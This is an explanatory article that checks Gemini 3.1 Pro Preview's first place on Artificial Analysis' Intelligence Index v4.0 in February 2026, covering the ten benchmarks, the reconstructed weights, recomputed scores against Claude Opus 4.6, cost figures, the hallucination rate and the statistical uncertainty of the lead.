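# Gemini 3.1 Pro's first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: how to check the score, the cost and the hallucination claim

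## What Artificial Analysis announced in February 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is a large language model, a program that writes text or computer code in response to requests. Google released it on 19 February 2026, and the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it first on version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index the same day. The index is a weighted average, on a scale of 0 to 100, of results on ten benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. According to Artificial Analysis' announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), the model scored four points more than the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, cost less than half as much to run through the whole index, and had the highest score on six of the ten benchmarks. The announcement also reports a hallucination rate of 50%, which is 38 percentage points below the 88% of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. This rate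 is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it left unanswered. The table gives the top five scores, rounded to whole points, from the chart in The Decoder's news item *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index v4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 57 |
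| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 51 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 51 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 50 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro no longer leads the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on a later version.

### The company and its index

Artificial Analysis began in 2023 as a side project. Micah Hill-Smith, now its chief executive, was building a research assistant for lawyers and needed to know which model was good enough and cheap enough for each step of the work. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview, he recalled that nobody was measuring this independently across all the models on sale. He and co-founder George Cameron put their own comparisons on a public website in January 2024. Two years later the company had just over 20 employees.

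The founders decided early on to run every test themselves instead of copying the scores that AI developers publish. Developers word their test questions differently, and the wording can decide the order of models that are only a few points apart. Hill-Smith cited Gemini 1.0 Ultra, saying Google gave the model 32 worked examples in every subject to show it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a test of general knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives all models the same instructions and no worked examples.

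The website is free. In the interview with Latent Space, the founders said the company makes money by selling subscriptions to standard reports to companies that are choosing AI products, and by running private tests to a customer's specification. A subscription for small organizations now costs $417 a month per user, according to Artificial Analysis' *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, and larger ones negotiate a price that includes workshops and advice. On its page for business customers, the company also offers AI laboratories "private benchmarking and launch support", so it hopes to sell services to the developers whose models it ranks. Its stated policy is that no provider can pay for a result, a change of method or a place on the site.

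The index is appealing partly because it gives each model a single score, from one procedure, usually within a day of the model's release, alongside figures for price and speed. Artificial Analysis says institutions including the US Federal Reserve, the Bank of England, the OECD, Reuters and the Financial Times have cited its work. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, a report on the launch of version 4.0, describes the company's rankings as "closely watched by developers and enterprise buyers". The education company DeepLearning.AI called the index an important measuring stick in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, and disclosed that its founder, Andrew Ng, had invested in Artificial Analysis.

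Version 4.0 of the index measured performance on ten sets of tasks in English text. VentureBeat went well beyond that when it reported, based on the February ranking, that Gemini 3.1 Pro was once more the most powerful AI model in the world. On its current methodology page, Artificial Analysis warns that the index has limitations and may not apply to every use, but says it knows of no more useful single measure for comparing language models.

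### How to read an entry in the ranking

A name such as "GPT-5.2" does not fully identify what the company tested, because many current models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. In the February comparison, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which offers low, medium, high and max, ran at max. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ran at xhigh, its top setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro offers low, medium and high. DeepLearning.AI's article on the release, *Gemini Takes the Lead*, lists Gemini's reasoning level in the index as unspecified and adds that the model uses high unless a developer chooses otherwise.

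The reasoning setting can matter more than the choice of model. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026), an announcement from two weeks earlier, includes results for Opus at max effort and with reasoning switched off. On CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, it scored 13% at max effort and about 3% without reasoning. But on a benchmark of command-line work, it did slightly better without reasoning, 49% against 46%. A buyer who plans to run a model at low effort to save time or money should not expect the score in the table.

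GLM-5, in fifth place, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Other companies can run it on their own machines and sell access to it. VentureBeat noted that many open-weight models carry licenses that fall short of the full definition of open-source software. The other four models in the table are proprietary. Their developers keep the parameters private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers.

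### The model that Google released

In its launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google presented the model as the successor to Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. A week earlier, Google had updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a separate mode for hard problems in science and engineering, and the post described 3.1 Pro as the underlying model that made the update possible. Artificial Analysis ranked 3.1 Pro without Deep Think. Consumers could use the model in the Gemini app and the note-taking tool NotebookLM, and developers and businesses could use it through Google's API and cloud services.

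Google released the model to developers and businesses as a preview, which is why its name in the ranking ends in "Preview". It wanted to validate the changes and keep improving the model, particularly on ambitious multi-step tasks, before making it generally available. The February score is for that preview and may not hold for a later release with a similar name.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a short technical outline. The model accepts text, images, audio and video, and it answers in text. The card gives little information about what changed since Gemini 3 Pro. It describes the new model as based on the old one and refers readers to the older card for the architecture, training data and hardware. Google has not disclosed the model's size. The model's ability to handle images, audio and video did not affect its score of 57, because version 4.0 of the index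 was text-only. Artificial Analysis also announced that the model ranked first on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of image understanding, but that result is not part of the index.

According to the card, the model has a context window of up to one million tokens, which is the most material it can take into account in a single request. A token is the unit of text that models read and write and that users are billed for, about three-quarters of an English word. Google's developer reference page, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, gives the exact limits as 1,048,576 tokens of input and 65,536 of output. Artificial Analysis' page on the model, also titled *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, estimates that a million tokens is roughly 1,500 A4 pages. Gemini 3 Pro had a context window of the same size.

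Developers of proprietary models usually charge by the token, with one rate for input (the text sent to the model) and a higher one for output (the text it generates). Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Opus 4.6. At these rates, sending a 10,000-token document and getting a 2,000-token reply costs 4.4 cents with Gemini (2 for input and 2.4 for output) and 10 cents with Opus (5 for each).

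That comparison assumes that both models write the same amount, which they seldom do. Reasoning text also counts as output, so a model with low rates can still be expensive if it reasons at length. Artificial Analysis therefore publishes a cost to run, which is the price of all the tokens a model uses to complete the index. Its claim of "less than half" refers to that figure, not the list price.

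VentureBeat reported that for requests with more than 200,000 input tokens, Google charged a higher rate of $4 per million input tokens and $18 per million output tokens. A prompt of 500,000 tokens, half the context window, therefore cost $2, compared with $1 at the lower rate, before output charges. Cached input, which is text that Google had already processed and the customer sent again, cost a tenth of the normal input rate, plus a storage fee of $4.50 per million tokens per hour.

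### The order before 19 February

Artificial Analysis had introduced version 4.0 of the index that January. The Decoder's news item on the launch, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, put GPT-5.2 first with 50 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 48. DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives GPT-5.2 51 points and the other two models the same scores. Perhaps the company updated its results between the two reports. The one-point discrepancy is as large as the gaps between neighboring models in The Decoder's ranking, so the order is weak evidence that one model was better than another.

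These scores cannot be compared with those from 2025. The best models had reached 73 on the previous version of the index, and the top score fell to about 50 because Artificial Analysis replaced three benchmarks, which leading models had nearly mastered, with harder ones.

On 6 February Claude Opus 4.6 took first place from GPT-5.2, which fell to second. Artificial Analysis called Opus the clear leader. In the chart published with the Gemini announcement, Opus scored 53, two points above GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook Opus on 19 February, making Google the third company to hold first place in the first two months of the year. It scored 57, nine points more than Google's previous model had scored in January, and that gain was larger than any gap at the top of the table.

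### Six benchmarks out of ten

Artificial Analysis listed the six benchmarks on which Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score. It scored 54% on Terminal-Bench Hard, which consists of coding and data-processing tasks on a command line, and 59% on SciCode, which consists of programming problems from scientific research. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many disciplines, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. On CritPt, a set of unpublished physics problems, Gemini scored 18%, while Opus had led with 13% at the start of the month. The hallucination rate comes from the sixth benchmark, AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 factual questions and a penalty for wrong answers.

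Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the next best model varied by benchmark. It led by more than five percentage points on CritPt but was only slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Terminal-Bench Hard.

Other models led on the remaining four benchmarks: GDPval-AA, which tests office work such as preparing presentations and analyzing data; 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, which simulates technical support for telephone customers; AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents; and IFBench, which tests following instructions. Gemini's results were mixed on agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. It led on the programming tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard but scored below Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 on the office work in GDPval-AA.

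The Decoder mistakenly wrote that the model ranked first in "six of ten categories". Version 4.0 of the index had only four categories (Agents, Coding, General and Scientific Reasoning), which contained ten benchmarks that Artificial Analysis calls evaluations. *Gemini Takes the Lead* correctly reports that the model came first on six of the ten benchmarks. The distinction matters for checking the ranking because the index weights the four categories equally, but not the ten benchmarks. A model can also come first overall without winning most of the benchmarks. Opus 4.6 had the top score on three when it took the lead on 6 February.

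## How ten benchmark results become one score

Artificial Analysis dropped three benchmarks in January 2026: MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. MMLU-Pro is a general-knowledge test with ten answer choices per question. AIME 2025 uses problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition with whole-number answers. LiveCodeBench contains Python exercises from programming sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro. On AIME 2025 it scored 96.68%, and GPT-5.2 scored 96.88%. Benchmarks with scores this close to the maximum are called saturated. A buyer can learn almost nothing from the gap of 0.2 percentage points on AIME 2025, and even a much better model could gain only about three more points.

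The same article gives two reasons to doubt such high scores. Models may have learned the answers from test questions in their training data, and developers may have tuned them to well-known tests, knowingly or not.

Their replacements were GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) and CritPt (research physics). GPT-5.2 scored highest on CritPt, with less than 12%, and several models solved none of the problems. The top score fell from 73 to 50 mainly because scores this low replaced scores above 90.

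### What counts as a correct answer

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the temperature for reasoning models at 0.6 in all the tests, unless a model's developer recommends another value. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, so a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The company therefore repeats many of the benchmarks. The score, known as pass@1, is the share of attempts that succeed. A model that solves a task on two attempts out of three gets two-thirds of the credit for it.

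If a provider's API fails, Artificial Analysis retries the request up to 30 times and then reviews the failure by hand. When a provider blocks a question on all of its APIs, the model may lose credit for it. Artificial Analysis describes the effect as immaterial.

### Command lines, telephones and scientific code

In Terminal-Bench Hard, a model works on a computer by typing commands, reading the output and choosing its next step. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute developed the benchmark with open-source contributors. Artificial Analysis uses 44 of its hard tasks, including modernizing a COBOL program, recovering a password, installing Windows XP and playing the text adventure Zork. Every model uses the same control program, Terminus 2. Each task has its own automatic tests, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes all of them. An attempt ends after 100 rounds of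 commands, two hours or one million input tokens, whichever comes first. Artificial Analysis says these limits mostly stop models that are stuck in a loop.

Each model makes three attempts at each of 44 tasks, or 132 attempts in total. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 53.8% corresponds to 71 successes and Claude Opus 4.6's 46.2% to 61. *Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)*, a page on a third-party site that lists benchmark results, gives Sonnet 53.03%, or 70 successes, so Gemini took first place on this benchmark by one success.

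𝜏²-Bench Telecom, from the company Sierra, simulates calls to a phone company's technical support. The model under test plays the support agent, and a second language model, Qwen3 235B, plays the customer. Both can act on the simulated system, so the agent sometimes has to talk the customer through a step instead of doing it. The problems concern loss of service, mobile data or picture messages. At the end, the software checks whether the fault is gone, for example whether the customer's mobile data works. A polite and plausible conversation earns nothing if the phone is still broken. Artificial Analysis runs 114 tasks three times each, with a limit of 100 steps. Gemini's 95.6% corresponds to 327 of 342 attempts, and Opus's 92.1% to 315.

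SciCode breaks programming problems from scientific research into steps. The model uses the problem, a scientist's background notes and the earlier steps to write a Python function for the next step. Artificial Analysis scores every step separately, so a model can earn credit on a problem it does not finish. Gemini scored 58.9% and Opus 51.9%. Both scores may be slightly too low, because the grading software stopped any program after 60 seconds. In September 2026 the company raised the limit to 300 seconds so that slow but correct code would no longer fail.

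### Long documents and exact instructions

Artificial Analysis built AA-LCR, a set of 100 questions about long documents such as company reports, government consultations and legal texts. Each question comes with about 100,000 tokens of material, and the model has to reason across several documents to answer it. Another language model compares the answer with the official one and marks it correct or incorrect. Until August 2026, this grader was a version of Qwen3 235B.

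In September 2026 the company released a revised version of AA-LCR that corrects 16 of the 100 official answers, and it warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Gemini's 72.7% and Opus's 70.7% come from the original version. At the weight worked out below, 16 percentage points on AA-LCR are worth one point on the index, so the errors could have lowered a model's index score by at most about a point. The errors matter less to the ranking, because every model was graded against the same answer key.

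IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its response, such as how many times to use a word or how to arrange the sentences. It has 294 prompts, and Artificial Analysis runs each five times. A program checks the responses, so no grader model is needed. Models often add an introductory sentence or bold type that nobody asked for, so the company uses a lenient mode that also accepts a response if it passes once asterisks or its first or last line are removed. Gemini scored 77.1% and Opus 53.1%, the widest gap between them among the eight benchmarks described here.

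### The three science benchmarks

Humanity's Last Exam comes from the Center for AI Safety. The full set has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. Artificial Analysis uses the 2,158 that need no image, so its scores are not directly comparable with results on the full set. Some questions are multiple choice and others need a short exact answer. A grader model, then OpenAI's GPT-4o, checked each response against the reference answer. Gemini scored 44.7% and Opus 36.7%, a difference of roughly 170 questions.

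Humanity's Last Exam includes questions selected partly by testing them on models available at the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The exam may therefore be biased against those models, and Artificial Analysis advises against comparing them with later ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did not exist then, so this does not affect the comparison between them.

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. They are the questions from a collection of 448 that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. A script extracts the answer letter from the model's response, taking the last one if the model gives more than one. Gemini scored 94.1% and Opus 89.6%, so GPQA Diamond was now about as close to saturation as MMLU-Pro had been when the company dropped it.

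More than 50 physicists from over 30 institutions wrote the problems in CritPt, which VentureBeat compares to the warm-up exercises a research leader might give a junior graduate student. VentureBeat counts 71 problems, but one is a published example, and Artificial Analysis tests models on the other 70, five times each. The model first works out a solution, then restates the answer as a number, a formula or a Python function that software can check. The benchmark authors' own server grades the answers. Gemini's score of 18% corresponds to about 63 correct answers in 350 attempts.

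The remaining two benchmarks report results differently. GDPval-AA gives each model an Elo rating, computed from head-to-head comparisons between models' work. AA-Omniscience contributes two numbers to the index. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate.

### The formula and its weights

Version 4.0 of the index is the average of four category scores. Each category score is itself a weighted average of the benchmarks in the category:

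- Agents = (2 × GDPval-AA + 𝜏²-Bench Telecom) / 3
- Coding = (2 × Terminal-Bench Hard + SciCode) / 3
- General = (AA-LCR + AA-Omniscience accuracy + AA-Omniscience non-hallucination + IFBench) / 4
- Scientific Reasoning = (2 × Humanity's Last Exam + GPQA Diamond + CritPt) / 4
- Intelligence Index = (Agents + Coding + General + Scientific Reasoning) / 4

Only part of this formula is documented. Artificial Analysis' version history confirms that each category counts for 25%, and *LLM Benchmark Results*, a website that combines several rankings, lists the benchmarks in each category. VentureBeat reported the weights of the two AA-Omniscience figures at the launch. The other weights are inferences from published scores, as the table shows.

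| Benchmark | Category | Weight in the index | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Agents | 16.7% | inferred from total scores |
| 𝜏²-Bench Telecom | Agents | 8.3% | inferred from total scores |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Coding | 16.7% | inferred from coding scores |
| SciCode | Coding | 8.3% | inferred from coding scores |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | General | 6.25% | reported by VentureBeat |
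| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | General | 6.25% | reported by VentureBeat |
| AA-LCR | General | 6.25% | equal share of the remainder |
| IFBench | General | 6.25% | equal share of the remainder |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Scientific Reasoning | 12.5% | inferred from total scores |
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific Reasoning | 6.25% | inferred from total scores |
| CritPt | Scientific Reasoning | 6.25% | inferred from total scores |

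The coding weights are the easiest to check, because Artificial Analysis also publishes a separate Coding Index made up of Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode. A third-party copy of Artificial Analysis' results gives Gemini a Coding Index of 55.5. Counting Terminal-Bench Hard twice gives (2 × 53.8 + 58.9) / 3 = 55.5, while a plain average would be 56.4. The two-to-one formula also gives exactly the 48.1 listed on the same site's page for Opus, *Claude Opus 4.6 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)*. For Sonnet 4.6 the formula gives 50.9 or 51.0, depending on rounding, and the site lists 50.9. These matches are strong evidence for the two-to-one ratio, provided that the main index weights the two benchmarks the same way the Coding Index does.

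In the General category, AA-Omniscience makes up 12.5% of the index, which leaves 12.5% for AA-LCR and IFBench together. The simplest assumption is that those two benchmarks have equal weight.

The total scores provide a check on the weights in the other two categories. The third-party site lists totals of 57.2 for Gemini and 52.9 for Opus, and the formula above gives 57.0 and 53.0. If GDPval-AA and 𝜏²-Bench Telecom had equal weights, the totals would be 59.3 and 54.6, which is clearly too high. Equal weights for the three science benchmarks would give 57.5 for Gemini, which is still plausible, and 53.6 for Opus, which is 0.7 points too high.

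The two models' total scores are not enough to determine every weight. For example, the formula would fit both models equally well with weights of 17.7% for GDPval-AA, 7.3% for 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, 18.3% for Humanity's Last Exam, 4.9% for GPQA Diamond and 1.8% for CritPt. But those weights seem an unlikely choice, and the ones in the table are all simple fractions.

### Rebuilding Gemini's 57

Most of the inputs are percentages and need no conversion. GDPval-AA does, because Elo ratings do not run from 0 to 100. According to its methodology, Artificial Analysis converts Elo ratings from AA-Briefcase, a newer benchmark, by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Ratings of 500 or less count as 0%, and ratings of 2,500 or more count as 100%. If the company treated GDPval-AA the same way in version 4.0, Gemini's rating of 1316 becomes 816 / 2,000, or 40.8%.

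In the next table, each result multiplied by its weight gives the index points it contributed. The GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt results come from Artificial Analysis' February announcement. The others come from the third-party copy, which has one more decimal place. The announcement also gives results for Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode, and they agree with the copy.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro's result | Weight | Index points |
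|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 40.8 (from Elo 1316) | 16.7% | 6.80 |
| 𝜏²-Bench Telecom | 95.6 | 8.3% | 7.97 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 53.8 | 16.7% | 8.97 |
| SciCode | 58.9 | 8.3% | 4.91 |
| AA-LCR | 72.7 | 6.25% | 4.54 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 53 | 6.25% | 3.31 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 50 | 6.25% | 3.13 |
| IFBench | 77.1 | 6.25% | 4.82 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 44.7 | 12.5% | 5.59 |
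| GPQA Diamond | 94.1 | 6.25% | 5.88 |
| CritPt | 18 | 6.25% | 1.13 |
| Total | | 100% | 57.0 |

The total matches the published score of 57. The small difference from the more exact figure of 57.2 may come from AA-Omniscience. The announcement gave Gemini's accuracy on that benchmark as 53%, but Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience*, listed 55.3% in early March. Using 55.3% gives a total of 57.2.

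A benchmark can add many points to a model's index score without helping much to tell models apart. Gemini got almost 14 of its 57 points from 𝜏²-Bench Telecom and GPQA Diamond, where it scored above 94%. Perfect results on both would have raised its index score by only 0.7 points, while a perfect result on CritPt, where it got 1.1 points, would have added 5.1.

Under the index's weights, the 38-percentage-point drop in the hallucination rate added 2.4 points to the score, about a quarter of Google's gain between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

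### Rebuilding Opus's 53

The Elo rating used here for Claude Opus 4.6 is 1606, which converts to 55.3%. It comes from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* on 6 March 2026, two weeks after the Gemini announcement. VentureBeat reported that the index freezes a model's rating when the model is evaluated, so the rating used in February may have been slightly different. Working backward from the published total of 52.9 gives a rating of about 1590.

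The hallucination rate can be calculated from accuracy and the Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In March, Opus had an accuracy of 46.4% and an Omniscience Index of 14, so it answered about 32.4% of the questions wrongly. Wrong answers and declined questions together made up 53.6%. Its hallucination rate was therefore 32.4 / 53.6, or about 60%, and its non-hallucination score was about 40%. This agrees with an earlier report by Artificial Analysis that the rate had risen two percentage points from Opus 4.5's 58%.

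The remaining results are from the third-party site, except for CritPt, which Artificial Analysis reported itself. Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)* lists the same figures, but prints the results for GPQA as 896% and Humanity's Last Exam as 367%, evidently with the decimal points misplaced. Both sites probably copied the numbers from Artificial Analysis, so their agreement on the other results shows only that neither site miscopied them.

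The last column of the table is the difference between the two models' scores multiplied by the weight of the benchmark. A positive number added to Gemini's lead, and a negative number reduced it.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Opus's index points | Effect on Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 77.1 | 53.1 | 3.32 | +1.50 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 53.8 | 46.2 | 7.70 | +1.27 |
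| Humanity's Last Exam | 44.7 | 36.7 | 4.59 | +1.00 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 50 | 39.6 | 2.48 | +0.65 |
| SciCode | 58.9 | 51.9 | 4.33 | +0.58 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 53 | 46.4 | 2.90 | +0.41 |
| CritPt | 18 | 13 | 0.81 | +0.31 |
| 𝜏²-Bench Telecom | 95.6 | 92.1 | 7.68 | +0.29 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.1 | 89.6 | 5.60 | +0.28 |
| AA-LCR | 72.7 | 70.7 | 4.42 | +0.13 |
| GDPval-AA | 40.8 | 55.3 | 9.22 | −2.42 |
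| Total | | | 53.0 | +4.0 |

### Where the four points came from

Gemini scored higher than Opus on nine of the ten benchmarks, including three where another model scored highest. Those nine put Gemini 6.4 points ahead. Opus scored higher on GDPval-AA, the test of office work, which reduced Gemini's lead by 2.4 points.

IFBench contributed the most to Gemini's lead over Opus, though the February announcement did not mention it among Gemini's strengths because another model scored higher. Opus was unusually weak on IFBench. It scored five percentage points lower than Opus 4.5, and Sonnet 4.6 scored only 57%, so the problem was not confined to one Anthropic model. If Opus had matched Gemini on IFBench, the lead would have been 2.5 points instead of four. The difference is important to buyers whose software needs text in an exact format, and less so to those who read the answers and can ask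 for a correction. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench from the index in June 2026.

Terminal-Bench Hard contributed 1.3 points to Gemini's lead over Opus, from ten more successful attempts out of 132. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini answered about 170 more questions correctly than Opus but gained only one point. Terminal-Bench Hard has few tasks and a high weight, so each successful attempt is worth about 0.13 index points, while a correct answer on Humanity's Last Exam is worth about 0.006.

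Gemini's CritPt result had little effect on the ranking. Gemini led by five percentage points on a benchmark weighted at 6.25%, which added 0.3 points to its lead on the index, about the same as its smaller lead on 𝜏²-Bench Telecom added. Artificial Analysis singled out the CritPt result as particularly notable, and it may well be notable as evidence about physics reasoning, since Gemini doubled its predecessor's score on problems that no model could have seen in published form.

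Gemini's lead came from the seven benchmarks kept from the previous version, which favored it over Opus by five points. The three benchmarks introduced in January, GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt, together favored Opus by about one point, because Opus's advantage in office work outweighed Gemini's in factual knowledge and physics.

When the results are grouped by category, the formula gives Gemini higher scores than Opus in Coding (55.5 to 48.1), General (63.2 to 52.5) and Scientific Reasoning (50.4 to 44.0). Opus scored higher in Agents (67.6 to 59.1). At the launch, VentureBeat suggested that companies with a particular use in mind look at the category scores as well as the total. For a company that wanted a model to prepare spreadsheets and presentations, Opus was the better choice, although the February ranking placed Gemini above it.

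## How firm the four-point lead was

Ten sets of tasks are only a sample of what a model can do, so luck may have contributed to Gemini's four-point lead, and the choice of weights certainly did. Google's models graded part of the work, and most of the test questions were public before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. The results and weights worked out above let us estimate how much each of these could have changed the ranking.

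### How much of the lead could be chance

Artificial Analysis announced the lead without a margin of error, but a reader can estimate one from the number of tasks in each benchmark. The usual measure is the standard error, the typical distance between a model's score on a limited set of tasks and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar ones. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p × (1 − p) / n).

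Terminal-Bench Hard is the benchmark most exposed to chance, because it has only 44 tasks and a sixth of the index's weight. Gemini made three attempts at each task and succeeded in 53.8% of all attempts. If a model either always solves a given task or never does, the second and third attempts add no information, so n is 44 and the standard error is √(0.538 × 0.462 / 44), or 7.5 percentage points. If every attempt is an independent draw with the same chance of success, n is 132 and the standard error is 4.3 points. The true standard error lies between the two. Multiplied by the benchmark's weight, it comes to between 0.7 and 1.3 index points from this benchmark alone.

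A lead is the difference between two scores, and both have errors. If the errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. On Terminal-Bench Hard, Opus's 46.2% is as uncertain as Gemini's 53.8%, so the 7.6-point gap has a standard error of 6.1 to 10.6 points. Statisticians usually want a difference to be about twice its standard error before they rule out chance. These results alone are therefore weak evidence that Gemini was better than Opus at command-line work.

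The next table pessimistically assumes that repeated attempts always agree on every benchmark. SciCode's steps come in groups from the same problem, so the table counts them as only 80 independent tasks. For GDPval-AA, the error comes from the ranges Artificial Analysis printed beside its ratings in April 2026, about ±27 rating points for Gemini and ±32 for Opus, which the table treats as 95% ranges.

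| Benchmark | Gemini's lead over Opus (percentage points) | Standard error of the lead | Standard error in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Hard | +7.6 | 10.6 | 1.77 |
| SciCode | +7.0 | 7.8 | 0.65 |
| AA-LCR | +2.0 | 6.4 | 0.40 |
| CritPt | +5.0 | 6.1 | 0.38 |
| 𝜏²-Bench Telecom | +3.5 | 3.2 | 0.26 |
| IFBench | +24.0 | 3.8 | 0.24 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +8.0 | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| GDPval-AA | −14.5 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
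| GPQA Diamond | +4.5 | 2.7 | 0.17 |
| AA-Omniscience (average of its two figures) | +8.5 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Whole index (points) | +4.0 | | 2.0 |

By this pessimistic estimate, the 4.0-point lead is about twice its standard error, and the 95% range is roughly zero to eight points. If repeated attempts are independent on the four benchmarks with a known number of repeats (Terminal-Bench Hard, 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, IFBench and CritPt), the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the range narrows to 1.4 to 6.6 points.

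Terminal-Bench Hard accounts for about three-quarters of the pessimistic variance (the square of the standard error). Without that benchmark, and with the other weights scaled up to compensate, Gemini would have led by slightly less, 3.3 points, but the evidence for its lead would have been stronger, with a standard error of 1.2.

Both estimates probably overstate the uncertainty, because they treat the two models' errors as unrelated. Gemini and Opus attempted the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection would have lowered both scores. *TraceDance* (2026), a paper on building tests of AI agents from records of real use, shows how much this can matter. It scored models on 107 small benchmarks, then drew 107 at random from the same set, allowing duplicates, and recomputed the ranking, repeating this 5,000 times. Claude Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 33.5%, with a 95% range of 28.7 to 38.2,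 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 29.3%, with a range of 24.8 to 34.0. Treating the errors as unrelated would put Opus 4.8's lead anywhere between −2.4 and 10.8 points. The redrawing gave a range of 1.7 to 6.6, and Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the draws.

That lead of 4.2 points is close to Gemini's, but its range may not apply to Gemini's lead because the tasks and models are different. For Gemini and Opus 4.6, a moderate correlation of 0.5 between their errors would cut the pessimistic standard error from 2.0 points to about 1.4. Artificial Analysis could estimate the range for Gemini's lead by doing the same redrawing with its own task-by-task results.

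If Gemini and its rivals repeated the same tasks, only variation between attempts could change the result, and that should contribute at most 1.3 points. It contributes almost nothing on AA-Omniscience. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, Artificial Analysis ran a sample of models ten times and found that the standard deviation of each model's Omniscience Index was below 0.005. This figure is presumably a fraction, equivalent to half a point on the index's scale of −100 to 100, because a single changed answer would move the index by more than 0.005 points. The company cites this stability as its reason for running the 6,000 questions only once.

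### Which of the smaller wins were firm

On four of the ten benchmarks, the gap between Gemini and Opus was far larger than chance would explain. Gemini's leads on IFBench, Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience were at least five times their standard errors, and so was Opus's lead on GDPval-AA. Together, these four benchmarks put Gemini ahead by only 1.1 index points, because Opus's lead on GDPval-AA, which tests office work, offsets most of Gemini's leads on the other three.

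The other 2.9 points come from six benchmarks on which Gemini's lead was less than twice the standard error, even assuming repeated attempts are independent. None of these leads would be convincing alone, but if the two models were equally good at all six benchmarks, the chance of Gemini finishing ahead on every one would be 1 in 64. The overall lead over Opus is therefore firmer than most of the individual benchmark results behind it.

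The claim that Gemini led six of the ten benchmarks is weaker. Its first place on Terminal-Bench Hard, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, rested on a single attempt, and a second run could easily reverse it. On CritPt, its five-point lead over Opus is between 0.8 and 1.8 standard errors. The improvement over Gemini 3 Pro, from 9% to 18%, is more persuasive.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested whether close results hold when the questions change. They looked for questions on which one developer's models did unusually well or badly for their overall ability, then ranked the models again on questions that showed little of this effect. The overall rankings barely changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90 to 0.95 between the old and new orders (1 means identical). But in four of the five benchmarks, between 31% and 47% of the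 pairs of models from different developers that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places. In the fifth, swaps were no more common than with a random choice of questions.

The finding matters most for small gaps, like the one point between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in January, or the single attempt between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6. Zheng and Yang did not test a four-point lead on an average of ten benchmarks.

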